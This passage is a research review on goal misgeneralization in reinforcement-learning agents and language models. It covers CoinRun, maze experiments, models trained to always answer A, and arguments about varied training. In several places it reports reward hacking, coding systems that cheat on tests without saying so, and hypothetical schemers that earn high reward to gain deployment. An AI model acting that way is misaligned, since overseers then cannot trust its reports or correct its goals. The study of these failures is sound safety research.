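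The comparison between CoinRun and the gridworlds is also rough. The CoinRun agents saw coloured pictures and trained on a fixed set of 100,000 levels, so at 2% they met about 2,000 different exceptional levels, many times over. The gridworld thresholds come from graphs with a logarithmic scale, which are easy to misread by a factor of two or three. The tenfold difference between the corner and the dish is more reliable, because both experiments used the same training method, network and maze size.

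### When exceptional levels come without rewards

Designers may not have a trustworthy reward for any exceptional levels. Armstrong and colleagues studied a case in which the agent can explore levels with misplaced coins but never sees its reward there. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), starts from ordinary CoinRun levels, where the agent does see its rewards. The agent then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and records images of the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions that both fit the training data, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

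The new pictures can show that the coin and the end of the level sometimes occur apart. They can't show which one the designers wanted, because no reward comes with them. Armstrong and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two candidate rewards. For the other agent, a person looked at one picture typical of each candidate and chose the one that showed success. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The table compares both with the ordinary agent and the random program:

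| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement, because the ACE agent beat the random program by 16.20 percentage points and the ordinary agent beat it by 3.63. The ratio is large mostly because 3.63 is small. The ACE agent reached the coin in about 13 more levels out of every 100 than the ordinary agent did, and it still failed to reach the coin in 28 of every 100 levels.

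The ACE agent's behaviour did change qualitatively, though. It turned back at the wall to get the coin behind it, and it was bolder near monsters. In one level, the ordinary agent stayed on the left, away from a group of monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, which ended the level before the monsters could harm it. Armstrong and colleagues don't separate the remaining failures into deaths and ignored coins, so it's unclear how much of the 28% was still goal misgeneralization.

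No human made a choice for the prudent agent, so its result best supports the claim that ACE uses no new information about the reward. Its score may be lower partly because the two candidates conflict. If touching the coin ends the level, as it does in the ordinary game, an agent can satisfy both only by reaching the end of the level before going back for the coin.

ACE still needs pictures from the new kind of level, and the agent that did best also trained on those levels, so ACE would not help if the first misplaced coin appeared after deployment. The human choice also worked because the alternatives were easy to recognize. With the yellow lines, the candidates might have been "bright in the green channel" and "bright in the red channel", and a person shown one picture of each might not see how they differed.

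Other researchers can't easily check the method, because ACE is proprietary and the paper does not give the algorithm. Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman worked for Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE, and Gorman was its cofounder and chief executive, according to Fortune (2023). They therefore had a commercial interest in the result. The paper's title claims to solve goal misgeneralization, although the paper tests the method on one game, in which the agent missed more than a quarter of the coins.

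### Asking a mentor

In CoinRun, Trinh and colleagues instead left the agent's goal unchanged and let a mentor take over in unfamiliar situations. The agent needed no exceptional levels, but the mentor had trained on them. The approach therefore still requires a mentor that knows what to do in such levels, though this could be a person who needs no training.

The researchers tried five measures of how uncertain the policy was about its next action, such as the probability of its most likely move. For each measure, they used the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels to set the threshold for asking for help. With all five, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and no measure was clearly better than the others. The anomaly detector did better than these measures when it used the network's internal activity, but only slightly better when it used the raw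 picture, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels.

These gains are weaker evidence about the agent than they seem, because an expert that controls the character for part of a level will steer it towards the coin whatever prompted the request. Random requests worked about as well as the anomaly detector and significantly better than all five uncertainty measures. They probably beat the uncertainty measures because they were spread over the whole level, while requests prompted by uncertainty came mostly after the agent had passed the coin.

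Much better rules for asking exist. The two networks that Trinh and colleagues trained directly on the test levels far outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone. But the approach is meant to work without training on those levels.

The same group (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) then searched more systematically for good rules for handing over control. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including Procgen games, and evaluated more than 2,600 rules. No method was consistently the best, and all fell far short of the best achievable rule.

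To choose among rules for when to ask for help without using test levels, they simulated the situation in the training levels. A weaker agent, trained on fewer levels, acted as the novice, and the real agent acted as the expert. This seems a sensible way to prepare for a loss of skill. It is less suited to a wrong goal, because the coin in CoinRun's training levels is always at the end. The weaker agent might die or get stuck, but running to the end would never count as a mistake, so the simulation can't favour a rule that makes the agent ask for help when the coin is in the wrong place.

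Theoretical work gives stronger guarantees but relies on stronger assumptions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent with access to a mentor can earn high reward even when some mistakes are permanent. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent weighs many possible models of its environment and hands control to a mentor when its estimate of future reward falls too low. It also hands over control at random times, but less often as time goes on.

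A trigger based on estimated reward would probably not have helped the CoinRun agent, because its critic still gave a high estimate at the end of a level with no coin there. The theoretical agent has an advantage because it can consider a model in which the end of the level gives no reward, whereas the CoinRun critic had learned a single estimate from levels where the end always gave one. Random requests would have been more useful in CoinRun, as they were for Trinh and colleagues. But their agent used the expert's action only for the step at which it asked and learned nothing from it, so it would have run past the next coin in the same way.

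## Language models trained on questions whose answer is always A

Most of the experiments so far used small networks that started from random weights. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, applied the corner maze design to language models. They trained models on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct option was always A, then tested them with the correct option in other positions. In training, a model could earn full reward by working out the answer or by choosing A without reading the question.

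### Correct rewards for two policies

Mishra and colleagues made multiple-choice questions from GSM8K, a collection of math word problems with numerical answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrote three wrong options for each problem, based on common mistakes in procedure. The training set has 1,266 questions in two versions. The correct option is always A in the biased version and can be any of the four letters in the unbiased one. The test set has 135 new questions with the correct option in random positions.

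Every rewarded answer in the biased version is correct, so nobody could find the fault by checking questions one at a time. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a model trained only on correct labels may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give.

The researchers trained ten models that could already follow instructions: five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion, and two Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a critic. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers applied it with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights.

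Training had three stages. The models first answered with a letter alone, then gave a letter followed by their reasoning, and finally wrote their reasoning before the letter, as in the test. They earned reward for the correct letter and the correct format, regardless of the quality of their reasoning or whether it agreed with the letter.

This design favours A more than the corner maze favoured the corner. A mouse that could find its way around the maze earned almost as much reward by seeking the cheese as by going to the corner. But a model that solves 67% of the problems earns the reward for correctness only 67% of the time, while one that always chooses A earns it every time. This gap is larger for weaker models, and it was probably widest in the first stage, when models had to pick a letter without writing down any working.

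### When the correct option moved

Most published comparisons are between two copies of a model, one trained on unbiased questions and the other on biased questions, whose answer is always A, so they show the effect of the fixed position, not the change from before training. The unbiased copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% of the test right and chose A 33% of the time, while the biased copy got about 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. For Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy was 82% for the unbiased copy and 31% for the biased copy, and the share of A answers was 26% and 94%, respectively.

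A model that always chose A would get about 25% right. We would expect Llama's 31% if it chose A whenever A was correct (25%) and chose another answer on about 6% of questions, nearly always correctly. It could evidently still solve some problems, but it rarely used the solution to choose its answer.

The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and seldom defaulted to A, although they trained with the same reward. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama 3.1-8B is larger than most of the models in the study. GRPO may be part of the explanation. It compares the score of each sampled answer with the average for that question, so when all the answers are correct, the model learns nothing from them. A model that already answers nearly every question correctly would therefore change little. Comparing each model's accuracy at the start of training with how far it later moved towards A could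 test this.

The correct answer to every biased question was A, so a model could learn either to answer correctly or to choose A. When the two differed, some models kept choosing the correct answer and others kept choosing A.

### Correct reasoning, wrong letter

Many of the models that switched to A still solved the problems in their written reasoning. One example is a question about the difference in price between two juice boxes. The biased Qwen2.5-3B model calculates the prices as $11 and $9 and correctly finds a difference of $2, but then chooses A, which is $3, instead of the correct option, D.

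Mishra and colleagues used two methods to measure how often a model reasoned correctly but gave the wrong letter. A simple program checked whether the last number in the reasoning was the correct answer, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the reasoning supported a verified solution. Each pair in the table gives the share of test questions where this happened, first according to the program and then according to the judge.

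| Model | Unbiased training | Biased training | Biased, then unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% / 11% | 29% / 43% | 18% / 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% / 6% | 19% / 66% | 0% / 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% / 3% | 2% / 5% | 0% / 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% / 2% | 16% / 29% | 1% / 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1% / 4% | 1% / 9% | 2% / 8% |

The two measures give very different results for Qwen2.5-3B. The program misses correct reasoning that ends on some other number, but the judge may credit too many answers with correct reasoning. The judge found correct reasoning behind a wrong letter in 31% of answers from Gemma 3 1B after unbiased training, compared with 6% for the program. The published figures for Qwen2.5-3B also seem to contain an error, since they give a spread of 2 percentage points between runs around an average of exactly zero. The 66% is therefore less certain than the general pattern,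 which appears on both measures in three of these five models.

The pattern is good evidence that these models could still do the maths. The order of the stages may have encouraged the split, because the models spent two stages choosing a letter before they wrote any reasoning. By the third stage, a model that had settled on A would earn the same reward whether its reasoning was sound or poor.

### Other subjects and further training

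The models also chose A more often on questions unrelated to the training. Mishra and colleagues gave them 50 questions on biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A for an average of 77% of them after biased training, compared with 27% after unbiased training. In one run, Qwen2.5-3B went from 34% to 82%. These differences are large, though small ones would mean little with only 50 questions.

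In a further test, the researchers asked models for help choosing between two careers, "earning money by killing people" and "earning money through honest work". When killing was option A, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B model chose it in 84% of 50 samples, compared with 4% for the original model. When the researchers swapped the options, the biased model never chose killing, so its earlier choices were due to the option's position rather than a preference for violence. Qwen2.5-3B chose killing as option A in 26% of samples, and most of the larger models almost never did.

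The researchers then trained the biased models for another 200 steps on the unbiased questions. Some went back to choosing answers much as the unbiased models did, while others still chose A too often. The bias was harder to remove outside maths. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84% of the MMLU questions, and the model still chose killing, listed as option A, in 70% of samples.

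GRPO itself may have slowed the recovery. Suppose it samples eight answers to each question from a model that chooses A 99% of the time. The chance that at least one answer has a different letter is

1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 8%.

In the other 92% of groups, every answer is A and earns the same reward for correctness, so the model gets no signal to try another letter. If a model chooses A 94% of the time, the chance that a group includes a different answer rises to 39%.

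Brown and Young's maze agents kept early goals that the second stage of training did not penalize. The language models' further training did penalize choosing A, but only on maths questions. That may be why a model's maths answers could recover while its answers on other subjects did not.

### A goal or a habit

Mishra and colleagues describe their result as goal misgeneralization in a language model. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* treats a proxy goal as a reward function. A function that gives a reward of 1 for choosing A and 0 for anything else would qualify as a proxy goal.

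However, goal misgeneralization also requires the agent to pursue the other goal competently, and choosing A takes no competence. The mouse had to find a new route to the corner in every maze, so the goal of reaching the corner explained many different sequences of moves. Saying that a model is trying to choose A explains no more than saying that it follows the rule "write A", so in Orseau and colleagues' terms, the device description is at least as good as the agent description. The models kept a real skill, but they used it in the reasoning, where it served the intended goal.

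A model with the goal of choosing A might at least produce reasoning that makes A look right. According to Mishra and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues saw something like this in 2023. When the answer to every example question in the prompt was A, their models wrote reasoning that justified A. The juice box answer contains no such reasoning.

"Habit" therefore seems the better word for these results. A stronger test would make A harder to reach, for instance by asking the model to write and order the options itself before choosing one. A model with a goal might arrange for the correct answer to be A, while a model with a habit would probably just write A at the end. Listing the options from D to A would also help, because the current tests don't distinguish learning to choose the letter A from learning to choose the first option.

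### Choosing among policies the model already has

A language model can already respond in many ways when reinforcement learning begins. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) studied how training selects among them in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first built a model whose starting policies they knew.

The experiment used easy science questions, each with one of two labels in front. Gemma 3 1B first learned two policies, named Alice and Bob, by imitating written examples. A response from the Alice policy begins "I am Alice", answers correctly if the question has Alice's label, and refuses to answer if it has Bob's. The Bob policy does the same with the names swapped. After this stage, the model used each name about half the time.

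The researchers then trained it with GRPO on questions with Alice's label, rewarding only correct answers. Over five runs, average accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. With Bob's label on the same kind of questions, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always responded as Alice. Three other models showed the same pattern. The largest, Gemma 3 27B, improved from 46% to 92% with the trained label and fell from 44% to zero with the other.

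A policy that answered under both labels would have received just as much reward in training. The original Gemma 3 1B behaved roughly like that, with 65% accuracy. But the imitation stage replaced this behaviour with two policies that each refused half the questions, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the one that received more reward.

The effect also occurred without the names, in a version where one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Training on the label that the Chinese-reasoning policy answered raised the share of Chinese reasoning under the other label from 40% to 95%, although the reward did not depend on language.

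Alice and Bob earned different rewards on the training questions, but in a further experiment two policies earned the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and taught a model three policies, each of which answers questions up to a cutoff year and refuses later ones. They then trained the model on questions labelled 2025, which the policies with cutoffs in 2025 and 2026 both answer.

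Their theory predicts which of the two should gain more. Let w_i be the probability that the model follows policy i, r_i the average reward of that policy, and R the average reward of the whole mixture. Each policy has an adjustable score η_i, and its probability is e^(η_i) divided by the sum of e^(η_j) over all the policies. Training changes the score at the rate

w_i × (r_i − R).

Two policies with equal rewards have the same r_i − R, so the one with the larger w_i gains faster. The table applies this to the proportions in the imitation data, assuming that a policy always answers correctly when it doesn't refuse. R is then 0.20.

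| Policy's cutoff | Starting probability | Reward on 2025 questions | Initial change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 2025 | 0.15 | 1 | +0.12 |
| 2026 | 0.05 | 1 | +0.04 |

The 2025 policy starts three times as likely as the 2026 policy. Under the formula, it is about 11 times as likely as the 2026 policy by the time it reaches 81%. In the experiment, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time after training on 2025 questions. After later training on 2026 questions, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout because none of the policies answered them.

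The theory assumes that training changes only the probabilities of a fixed set of policies. That fits a model built as a mixture of policies, but an ordinary language model can also learn new behaviour. The experiment is still a concrete example of inductive bias. When two behaviours earn the same reward, training can widen the gap in favour of the one that was more likely at the start.

### A cue with a familiar meaning

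Associations from a model's earlier training can have a similar effect. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on 500 factual and 500 maths questions. The model could search the web or run Python code. In each run, they added a cue, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, to every question of one kind. If every factual question had the tag, the model could learn either to search when it needed a fact or to search when it saw the tag.

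The web index tag made the model search on 40.1% of questions in a separate maths test, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Cues that suggested programming, which had accompanied the maths questions in training, barely increased the use of Python on factual questions. The model's validation accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%, but it had made little progress in maths. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well.

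To separate the effect of consistent pairing from the effect of the cues' meaning, they put the programming cues on the factual questions. These cues now accompanied successful searches as consistently as the web index tag had, but they increased needless searching by at most 3.5 percentage points. Consistent pairing was evidently not enough for a large effect, which appeared only when the cue already suggested searching.

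### Cheap crews and fair crews

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to choose a model's motive through the documents it was trained on before it learned a task. The task, set in an invented world, is to assign crews to trading voyages. The model can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which sets minimum qualifications and then gives priority to crews that have had less work. The models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who did one or the other, then on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required.

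The table shows which crews GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, chose when the two rules required different ones. The first number is the share of choices that followed the charter, and the second is the share that went to the cheapest crew. The remaining choices went to other crews or were unreadable. In the last two columns, 164 of the examples (2%) showed a choice that fitted only one rule.

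| Documents about | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Unrelated subjects | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Minimizing cost | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined which rule the model followed. Without relevant documents, the model tended to choose the cheapest crew. The smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 4B, chose the cheapest crew about 80% of the time regardless of what it had read.

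Training on 164 clear examples had more effect than training on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the charter. Baines and colleagues write that the preference reversed in both directions, but this slightly overstates the result for GLM-4.5-Air, which still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew after training on text about minimizing cost. Most of the results come from a single training run.

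As in CoinRun, exceptions had a large effect even at 2%, perhaps because the model already knew about both rules and had little new to learn. The comparison is rough because these models learned by imitating correct choices, which are more informative than rewards.

The result changed when the researchers trained Gemma 4 26B with GRPO instead of imitation. Models that answered without written reasoning came to prefer the cheapest crew, and reading about the charter made a difference of only 8 percentage points. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often went through the charter's rules, sometimes quoting phrases from the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

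This may be partly because the charter is harder to apply. Finding the cheapest crew mostly means comparing prices, while the charter requires several checks on each crew and up to four tie-breaks. Either rule earns full reward in training if the model applies it perfectly. But a model that sometimes makes mistakes with the charter will earn more by comparing prices, just as a model that sometimes makes mistakes in maths will earn more by choosing A.

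## What the experiments imply for the argument from varied training

In most of these experiments, training left the agent an easier way to earn reward than the one the designers intended. The argument from varied training holds that enough variety would close off every such shortcut. It has three steps:

1. Every proxy goal comes apart from the reward in some environment, so if training covers enough different environments, each proxy will fail in at least one of them.
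2. An agent that pursues a proxy loses reward where the proxy fails, and training then changes the agent. Only a goal that earns reward in every environment survives.
3. The agent therefore ends up with a goal defined by what stayed constant.

Thane Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022) makes a strong case that varied training produces wrapper-minds, agents in which one fixed goal directs everything else. Ruthenis grants that many tasks don't require a wrapper-mind, since a calculator does arithmetic without any goals and a collection of quick habits often earns just as much reward. But he argues that habits can't be enough for an agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar situations, because any collection of habits is a proxy that fails somewhere. Only an agent explicitly aimed at the right goal would do well everywhere. He adds that some environments offer barely enough resources to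 succeed, so an agent that uses any of them on a second goal will fail there, and training will remove that goal too.

Ruthenis's example is an agent trained on a boat-racing game that keeps changing. The race moves into space, or the agent has to win by designing the fastest ship or by coaching the pilot. Winning is the only thing these tasks have in common. He expects real training to push agents toward being perfect race-winners, but perhaps to stop partway, at a proxy.

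### Variety in the wrong places

The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels, and the coin was at the end of every one. Step 1 therefore depends more on which features vary across the environments than on how many environments there are.

Suppose an intended goal has 1,000 possible proxies. Of these, 990 each fail in a random 1% of levels, and the other ten never fail because the generator never varies the relevant feature. After n levels, the expected number of proxies that have not yet failed is

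990 × 0.99^n + 10.

That is about 372 after 100 levels and 10.04 after 1,000. Another 99,000 levels would only bring it down to 10.

In addition to its three steps, the argument therefore needs the premise that only one candidate goal stays constant throughout training. This was false in the coin experiment, where the coin and the end of the level were both constant goals, and in the yellow-line experiment, where colour and shape were both constant. In the later version of the yellow-line experiment, the agents' preferences also varied with the random seed, so no rule based on which features stayed constant could have predicted them.

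Ruthenis would say that these environments were not varied enough. He thinks ideal training, with full diversity and no remaining error, would single out one goal. A commenter replied that this makes the claim true by definition. If every counterexample shows only that training wasn't varied enough, then "varied enough" just means "varied in whatever way produces the intended goal".

The criticism seems right about the general claim, but in a simple game the designers can say in advance what variety is needed. In CoinRun, the coin's position has to vary independently of the end of the level, and agents trained with coins in many places did pursue the coin. It's much harder to specify the variety needed for a system that will work in the real world because, as the commenter pointed out, the designers would have to foresee every kind of unfamiliar situation the system might get itself into.

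### Proxies that seldom fail

In Step 2, a single failure is enough to eliminate a proxy. By that standard, nearly all of the 990 proxies are gone after 1,000 levels. But an agent pursuing any one of them would lose at most 1% of its reward, and in the gridworld version of the corner maze, agents trained in the ordinary way still went to the corner when 1% of levels were exceptions. So the argument needs a second premise, that training also removes goals that are nearly constant. This premise fails when exceptions are rare enough, and the threshold differed from game to game.

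Training can correct a habit that repeatedly reduces the agent's reward. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another of Shah and colleagues' games, in which the agent earns reward by chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy always leaves seven or eight. The agent first learned to chop trees however few were left, and later learned to chop only when more than six remained. This sequence seems to have been repeatable, since the researchers ran 256 copies of the experiment. Chopping too many trees reduced the agent's future harvests, so the pressure against this habit was much steadier than the pressure from a rare maze with misplaced cheese.

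A proxy can also survive because the agent never tries anything better. The commenter on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* gave the example of a racing boat that scores points early in training by circling in a lagoon. Those points reinforce the circling, so the boat rarely reaches the finish line and has little chance to learn that finishing brings more reward. In another example, a chess program learns to protect its king, and then the training changes to reward only exposing it. The program never exposes the king, so it never gets the reward and doesn't change.

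Ruthenis replied that such a habit could survive but would not develop. A boat that always circled once before winning the race would learn to make shorter circles, never more elaborate ones. That may be true, but a habit can cause trouble in a new situation without developing.

Something like the chess example probably happened to the language models that chose A 99% of the time. Further training rewarded other letters, but the models seldom tried one. Brown and Young's two-stage maze agents kept their early goals because nothing in the second stage penalized those goals. In both cases, the environment changed without producing much of the loss that step 2 relies on.

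### From reward to motive

Step 3 infers what the agent pursues from what earned reward. The commenter pointed out that this combines the question of how an agent's motives are organized with the question of what they are aimed at. Even if training produced an agent with a single fixed goal, that goal could be something that was only correlated with reward. If the agent were smart enough to work out which behavior training rewards, it could perform as well as an agent with the intended goal. Training it in more environments might teach it more about what the designers want without changing its own goal.

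We can't infer an agent's internal structure from its behavior in training without some account of inductive bias. The experiments support this, since the CoinRun policy and critic came to rely on different features after the same training, and one maze agent responded to both the cheese and the corner.

Ruthenis then narrowed his argument to environments so varied that an agent could not store all the habits it would need. He argued that the agent would have to invent new ways of acting, and that training would strengthen the mechanism that invents them only if it served the intended goal. His opponent answered that skill at inventing strategies is useful for almost any goal, so training could improve the skill without determining which goal the agent uses it for.

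The game experiments slightly support the opponent's side. The agents could still jump and find a path in new levels, but they used these skills to pursue the wrong things. However, they weren't inventing strategies in Ruthenis's sense, so the evidence is only an analogy.

### When the objective itself changes

The argument also assumes that the model has a single goal. Training for current language models often alternates between different reward functions and the imitation of written examples. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* (2026) predicts that this will have one of three outcomes, depending on how the training regimes (periods of training with their own data and objective) relate to each other. The post rejects the ideas that the model will pursue a weighted sum of all its objectives or only the latest one.

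| | The model can easily tell the regimes apart | The model can't tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns in one regime helps in the others | one general strategy | one general strategy |
| Gains in one regime come at the expense of another | a separate strategy for each regime | continual overwriting |

The post calls these outcomes an ecological generalist, a conditional policy and strategy churn. With a conditional policy, the model also learns a switch that selects the strategy for the current regime. Frequent regime changes favor shared strategies because the model has less time to build separate ones.

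The argument from varied training depends on a single strategy working well in every regime, because only then does the model settle on something constant. If the regimes reward conflicting behavior and the model can tell which one it is in, more variety produces more strategies, each tied to its own regime. Such a model could behave well throughout an evaluation and differently elsewhere.

Designers may be able to influence whether a model learns one disposition for all of its training or a different one for each regime. Suppose one regime rewards code that cheats on its tests and another teaches the model to be helpful and honest. These conflict, so the model may learn to behave differently in each. But if the prompt in the first regime openly asks for code that works only on the given tests, the model is following instructions when it writes that code, and the same helpful disposition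 can earn reward in both.

The post reports no experiments, and commenters questioned parts of it. One saw no reason for a model trained on one regime and then another to learn the switch, because it would never have to choose between them. The reply was that the post was about alternating regimes.

Another commenter described some relevant evidence from a workshop paper, in which researchers trained networks on regression problems (fitting a line to data) and kept changing the set of problems. Some networks learned a general method that also worked on new problems, while others memorized the current set and kept overwriting it. The researchers saw overwriting more often when the set changed more slowly. They did not test for separate strategies.

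Of the experiments covered so far, the two-stage mazes are the closest to this account. The agents' preference for a shared colour grew, as expected of a shared strategy, but their early preferences also survived, which doesn't quite match any of the three outcomes. The post's argument depends on an outdated strategy earning less reward in the next regime, and in those mazes it usually didn't.

Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with question dates shows that training doesn't always favor a shared strategy, even when the model already has one. Their model had a policy that could answer both the 2025 and the 2026 questions, but training on 2025 questions mostly strengthened a narrower policy that was more common to begin with.

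### Motivations that fit training equally well

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) offers a way to think about goals that training can't tell apart. It treats an AI's behavior as the work of many cognitive patterns, computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. The model describes three kinds of motivation that could all be as successful as possible:

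- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected by training.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, and earns high reward so that its developers will deploy it and give it influence.
- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives that together earn full reward. A coding system might want to pass tests in some tasks and to please an automated judge in others.

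All three would behave in the same way during training. The post compares its model loosely to Bayesian inference, in which the odds between two motivations A and B after training would be

(prior odds of A to B) × (how well A fits training / how well B fits training).

If A and B fit equally well, the second factor is 1 and training doesn't change the odds. The prior covers everything else that affects how likely a motivation is, such as its simplicity, how fast the AI can act on it and what the AI learned from text before reinforcement learning. In Baines and colleagues' voyage experiment, for example, the documents GLM-4.5-Air had read beforehand largely determined which rule it learned from the same ambiguous examples.

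The model partly supports the argument from varied training. Suppose an AI has no motive suited to a new training environment but knows which actions would earn reward there. If a broader motive leads it to take those actions, training strengthens that motive. Varied training therefore makes kludges of narrow motives less likely. But it favors schemers as much as fitness-seekers, and neither necessarily has the goals the designers intended. A kludge may also be enough if the developers use only a handful of reward functions, because the AI then needs only one motive for each.

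The small game agents had no information that they were being trained, so they could not have been fitness-seekers or schemers in the full sense. The maze agent that responded to both the cheese and the corner is closest to a kludge. The keys result also has a parallel, since the agent came to pursue keys, which were a useful means, without regard to what they were for.

Simplicity is the most common proposal for what decides between goals that fit training equally well. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* gives a geometric version, in which a simple goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters. With three parameters, fixing one leaves a plane of solutions and fixing two leaves only a line, and a search is more likely to end up on the plane. The post presents this as a guess and proposes experiments to test it. A commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things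 matters more than the number of solutions. The tree results are consistent with both views, because the simple habit also came first.

The order of training is also a problem for the behavioral selection model, which considers a single typical episode instead of the history of training. According to the post, the model won't be much help if each change depends heavily on what the AI has already learned. Brown and Young found such a dependence, though it explained only a small part of their agents' preferences. A commenter noted that the model also leaves out the possibility that a capable AI may reflect on its own motives and change them.

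### Was "go right" an error?

Some people don't consider the CoinRun result a failure. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but running right earned the same reward in every training level, so it was a correct solution to the problem they gave the agent.

This is true of the training levels. But the game's code did specify the coin, since touching the end wall without it earns nothing, and that rule was the same in the test. The designers trained the agent only on levels where the rule made no difference. Judged by the reward function, the agent failed in the test, although it had no way to learn the rule from those levels.

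In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, objects to the usual name for these failures because he thinks it suggests that the agent had the right concept and extended it badly. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that "generalization" just describes what an agent does in new situations after training in others, and that "mis-" expresses the programmer's point of view, as when she says her software did the wrong thing. Another commenter still found the word misleading, because it implies that one way of generalizing is naturally correct, and suggested "malgeneralization".

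A commenter who helped write the definition that Langosco and colleagues use admitted in the same discussion that it has flaws, including that it applies the reward function outside the situations used in training. This is harmless in CoinRun, because the code sets the reward for reaching a misplaced coin. In a task without such a rule, people could reasonably disagree about whether the agent had made a mistake.

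The objection doesn't apply when training did favor the intended goal. In 1% of the training mazes, the cheese was away from the corner and only reaching it earned reward, so agents that went to the corner anyway lost reward during training. Agents that kept collecting shields after the last monster had gone also lost reward, at least slightly.

### Would a capable agent notice?

Most of the game agents were small networks that started from random weights, and many had no memory. A capable system that saw a coin in the middle of a level might realize that its task could be to reach either the coin or the end of the level, since its training fits both. It could then treat the two as about equally likely and try both, or ask someone. The CoinRun agent could do none of this. Langosco and colleagues also suggest that an agent trained with the coin always in the same place may not recognize it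 elsewhere, and a more capable system would probably not have that problem.

However, a misplaced coin is ambiguous only to an agent that wants to do what its designers meant. An agent whose goal is to reach the end faces no ambiguity, however intelligent it is. Even if it understands that its designers wanted it to get the coin, it may have no reason to do so.

Soares makes this point about an imagined AI trained to make people happy. It might pursue a distorted idea of happiness, or a mixture of unrelated desires that happened to produce happy people under training conditions. He worries that people dismiss both problems as a lack of skill that smarter systems will overcome. He notes that GPT-4 could already explain why filling people with opiates doesn't count as making them happy, but this understanding doesn't have to guide an AI's actions. Similarly, evolution made humans intelligent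 enough to invent condoms, but they never tried to maximize their genetic fitness.

The experiments contain milder versions of this gap. The agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres kept doing so even though, as DeepMind (2022) points out, it could observe the penalties. Some language models worked out the right answer before writing A. A missing skill could explain the agent's behavior, and habit could explain the models' answers, so neither case is strong evidence of an agent that understood the intended goal and pursued another.

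More capable systems also fail to do what their users want. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), current systems quite commonly cheat when they work for a long time on very difficult tasks, and their outputs don't make the cheating clear. This account rests on the author's own experience with the systems. Training may also have rewarded cheating, in which case the fault lies in the reward and the behavior isn't goal misgeneralization. The cheating shows that greater capability doesn't by itself bring the intended behavior, but it provides little evidence about which constant features capable systems keep as goals.

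The objection weakens predictions about which goal a capable system will adopt. Pretraining gives a model some information about what people usually want, and under the behavioral selection model this could make the intended motivation likely from the start. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept answering correctly even though choosing A would always have earned the reward. A randomly initialized network lacks this prior knowledge, so its tendency to go to the end of the level is weak evidence of what a large language model would do. Prior knowledge can make some of the goals that fit the training data more likely than others, but it doesn't make the data less ambiguous.

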